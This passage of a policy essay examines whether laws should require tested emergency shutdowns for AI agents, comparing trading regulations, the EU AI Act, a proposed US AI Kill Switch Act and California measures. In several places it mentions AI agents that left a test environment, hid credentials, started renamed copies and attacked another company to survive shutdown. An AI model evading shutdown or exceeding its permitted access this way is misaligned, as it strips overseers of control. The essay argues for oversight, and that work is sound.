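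OpenAI's new plan follows some of this advice. It will specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. The company is also developing automated security tests in which its own models look for weaknesses. These tests can show whether a barrier holds, but not whether staff can shut down agents that have got past it. OpenAI's report does not describe any shutdown drill, past or planned. Laboratories and governments may have held such drills privately, but outsiders cannot count them as tested oversight without published results.

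A useful exercise would include the conditions that made the July incident hard to stop. The organisers could give a harmless agent two accounts and a rented server, hide a working key in shared storage, and start a second copy of the agent under another name. The staff would receive only the first alert. If the staff stopped the original agent in ten minutes but needed four hours to find the key, the organisers should record four hours.

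Outside companies should take part too, because the developer may not own all the controls. The organisers could ask a cloud provider to suspend the rented server, and ask a company in Hugging Face's position to work out whose agent is attacking it. Even a tabletop exercise could show whether each firm has a phone number that someone answers at night.

Governments could rehearse the later steps of the Brown ladder with a willing data-centre operator. At a quiet time, an official would order the shutdown of one part of the site, including its batteries and generators, and an observer would time how long the computers kept running. The operator should also practise checking that the order is genuine, because a criminal or an AI agent could send a false one.

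## Should the law require a stop, or proof that it works?

Few laws require exercises like these. Most rules for fast automated systems require a company to have some way to stop them. Trading rules add regular reviews or tests, but the company usually judges the results itself.

### What trading firms have to test

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size looks wrong. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch or explicitly require brokers to test the controls by sending a bad order through them. Knight Capital's chief executive signed such a certificate five months before the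 firm's collapse.

Since 2018, the EU's Regulation 2017/589 has required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order, which lets it cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must periodically test whether the responsible staff can reach each other outside trading hours.

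Once a year, the firm assesses its own systems and tests its plans for handling a disruption. Those plans must allow it to shut down a trading program without causing disorder in the market. The firm also runs a stress test with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. Such a test could reveal that a monitoring screen lags when trading is heavy, as Knight's did. It would be less useful against a single very large order like Citigroup's.

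The regulation sets a time limit for the alert but not for the staff's response to it. Citigroup's London desk was subject to Britain's version of these rules in May 2022, but its staff took over 14 minutes to cancel the mistaken order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million two years later. A fine of that size gives other banks a reason to improve, but regulators can't use it to identify banks whose staff would be just as slow.

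In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of firms that trade with their own money. The regulator found that controls had generally improved since its 2018 review, but the quality of the yearly self-assessments varied, and some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. A firm with such staff could finish its self-assessment on time every year without learning whether its kill function works.

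### Europe's stop button for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. General-purpose coding agents don't automatically count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and halt them in a safe state. The design should also help overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since even training doesn't eliminate the bias.

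Article 14 doesn't require drills. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't set an exam or a target time for a shutdown. The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for the police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The Act doesn't require anyone to test these reviewers by planting false matches and counting how many they catch.

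The Act does require providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Langer and colleagues suggest including the overseers in those tests, but a less careful provider could test only the software and describe the oversight in its technical documents. For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so an outsider may not notice that the overseers were never tested until something goes wrong.

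In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The people writing the standards could use the delay to specify a trial with real overseers.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would check

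The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would then have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check this through an audit or inspection.

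This audit does check the result, but only after the emergency. The bill requires no regular tests beforehand. DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring a shutdown capability and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. It could perhaps interpret "maintain" to include testing. It could also subpoena a company's test records, but only if the company had run tests.

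One clause could weaken the requirement further. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for defects that companies find in their own tests, because it encourages them to look. But the clause doesn't distinguish tests from emergencies, so a company whose stop failed when DHS ordered a shutdown might repair it three weeks later and argue that it owed nothing. Limiting the clause to defects found in tests would remove this loophole and give companies a stronger reason to test.

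The reporting deadline is also too long for some incidents. A company would have 15 days to tell DHS, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in about three days.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presented the bill as an answer to that attack, but the bill might not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could dispute whether the testing exclusion applies, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The bill would also let DHS extend its coverage to more companies and systems, but not broaden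 the definition of an incident.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, a California Democrat who introduced it with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. He is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which might be a better place to require a regular test.

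### From a verified switch to a verified protocol

California has come closer to requiring proof, but has not done so. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. One version would also have required outside audits from 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030, but removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

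SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans and holds them to their own commitments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether they comply and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A broken shutdown control could easily go unnoticed, since even its developer may not know it is broken.

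Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had attacked other companies. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed a state agency to study a kill switch for advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying that it works "on an ongoing basis". Of all these rules and proposals, this wording comes closest to requiring a proof test. But the order called only for a study and, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted, did not require companies to install anything.

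The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared two months later. According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. It also calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) says this power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself.

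The change from a verified switch to a verified protocol could matter a great deal, because an inspector could verify a protocol by reading the written procedure, without anyone pressing the switch. The governor's list of recommendations sets no interval for tests and no pass mark. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, but such powers are only useful if the company's controls work. Legislators could remove the ambiguity by defining "verified" as a successful halt of a running system, within a stated time, in front of an independent observer.

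Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that trust has to come from "verification, not pinky promises". The organisations that would do the verifying will take longer to put in place, because Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for their applications.

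Congress could also block the plan. The original version of a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

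| Rule or proposal | Requires a stop? | Requires regular tests? | Requires an outside check? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Automatic order limits, but no kill switch | Yearly review | No | In force |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Yes | Yearly self-assessment, stress test and continuity test | No, though supervisors can ask for details | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No | For some systems, before sale | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
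| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | After an ordered shutdown | In committee |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Yes | Yes, at no stated interval | Yes | Awaiting legislation |

### The case for mandatory tests

A company that tests its emergency stop may find that it doesn't work. It then has to pay for the repair and perhaps explain the failure to its customers, while a competitor that never tests has no failed test to report. A legal duty to test would remove the competitor's advantage.

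Supporters of the Kill Switch Act sometimes suggest that the market already rewards good controls. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the announcement from Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If that incentive were strong, AI companies would presumably advertise their test results, but Guidelight found that most large developers have published little evidence of tested containment plans.

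Existing AI laws mainly require documents rather than proof that a stop works. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills with rules abroad and found several recurring requirements, including a safety framework, publication of that framework and a risk assessment. A company could meet all three even if its emergency stop didn't work.

Governments require practical tests in other fields. Operators at American nuclear plants have to pass an operating test every year, and many countries require airports to test their screeners with fake weapons. But the operators at Three Mile Island had passed their tests before the accident, and a shallow test of an AI kill switch could be just as misleading.

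The same arithmetic that engineers use for shutdown valves gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose a company's stop has a 10% chance of failing if nobody tests it and a 1% chance with monthly tests. The company needs it once every ten years, and a failure costs $100 million, the level of economic damage at which the Kill Switch Act would count an unintended action as an incident. Testing then saves an average of:

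0.1 × (0.10 − 0.01) × $100 million = $900,000 a year

If each monthly test costs $50,000, the company spends $600,000 a year, so the tests are worth their cost. That is only 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. The same tests would save just $9,000 a year for a small firm whose worst failure would cost $1 million, which is a good reason to exempt it.

### Cost, paperwork and secrecy

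The main danger of a mandatory test is that companies will prepare only for the test. If the law required one successful shutdown every January, engineers could get everything ready in December. They could also choose an easy case, such as stopping one agent on one server, when the harder problem is stopping hundreds of agents with stolen credentials.

Inspectors could make tests harder to rig by choosing the date and the fault themselves. They could also repeat a random sample of the company's own tests. Suppose a company reports 1,000 successful halts a year, but 10% would fail if repeated. An inspector who repeats 30 has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). Sampling suits software because an inspector couldn't attend a test after every code change.

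The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, says a proposed requirement for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, to assess models before release would have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. But the institute thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five leading laboratories.

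ARI (2026) proposes that the government examine every covered developer from the outset, perhaps with help from accredited private verifiers later. California would rely more on independent organisations. Either approach could work, but independence doesn't guarantee competence. Irregular, for example, misconfigured tests for Anthropic and Meta.

A detailed test standard could also become obsolete quickly. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. This risk is greater for rules on how to build a kill switch than for a requirement to show that one works. A law could require a company to halt a set number of agents within a set time and let it decide how. Regulators would still need to revise the test scenario as agents found new ways to survive a shutdown.

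Another objection is that test reports would tell attackers how to defeat the stop. A report that an agent survived because it had hidden a key in shared storage would be useful to criminals, and possibly to other agents. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' submissions from public records laws. This would keep the weak points secret, but customers and researchers could not tell a tested stop from an untested one. Regulators could publish how many times the company tried to stop the agent, how often it succeeded and how long it took, and withhold how the agent evaded the stop until the company had repaired the fault.

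### Who holds the switch?

The law can require firms to test a stop without giving the government control of it. Regulation 2017/589 leaves trading firms in charge of their own kill functions. The American and Californian proposals combine a duty on the company with a power for officials to order a shutdown, and that power is much more contentious.

An official could order a shutdown by mistake or threaten one to punish a company. This is a reasonable worry because the Kill Switch Act defines a loss of control broadly. The definition includes a system that pursues an unintended goal by disobeying its developer in any "high-stakes context". DHS would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, keep its order proportionate and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request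 would be treated as denied if DHS didn't respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

If a mistaken full shutdown of a service that many firms depend on cost them $20 million an hour, they would lose $2.4 billion in five days. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill has raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and it could choose a narrower measure, such as slowing the system down. That choice would be easier to trust if DHS and the companies had rehearsed it.

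The penalties may also be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would make about $1.4 million a day, so it would have a strong financial reason to obey. A company that earned $20 billion a year would make about $55 million a day, and could in theory profit even after paying the fine. The government could still go to court to enforce the order, and few companies would want that publicity.

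Without a new law, officials may improvise. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is a good argument for a shutdown power with written limits and a route of appeal. Tests would still be needed, because even a clear legal order has no effect if the company's shutdown control is broken.

Some of the industry now accepts requirements for both a stop and proof that it works. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. For high-consequence systems, it proposes an externally controlled "safety brake", a "tested backstop" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. It also proposes that governments and companies hold exercises for severe incidents, including some across borders. Microsoft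 sells cloud services and security software, so it could profit from such rules. The paper's executive summary doesn't specify who would test the brake or how often, which will determine how much assurance the tests provide.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that Britain's government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The argument in the headline is that Britain would remain at the mercy of superintelligent systems built in the United States. A British shutdown order would have little effect on a model running in an American data centre unless its owner chose to obey.

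That objection doesn't apply to Washington or California, whose laws can reach most of the leading developers. It is only partly right for Britain, because much of the harm an AI agent can do depends on the accounts and permissions its users give it. Britain already requires trading firms to have a kill function, wherever their software was written. It could also require a British bank or hospital to show, in a yearly test, that it can cut off an American agent's access to its systems.
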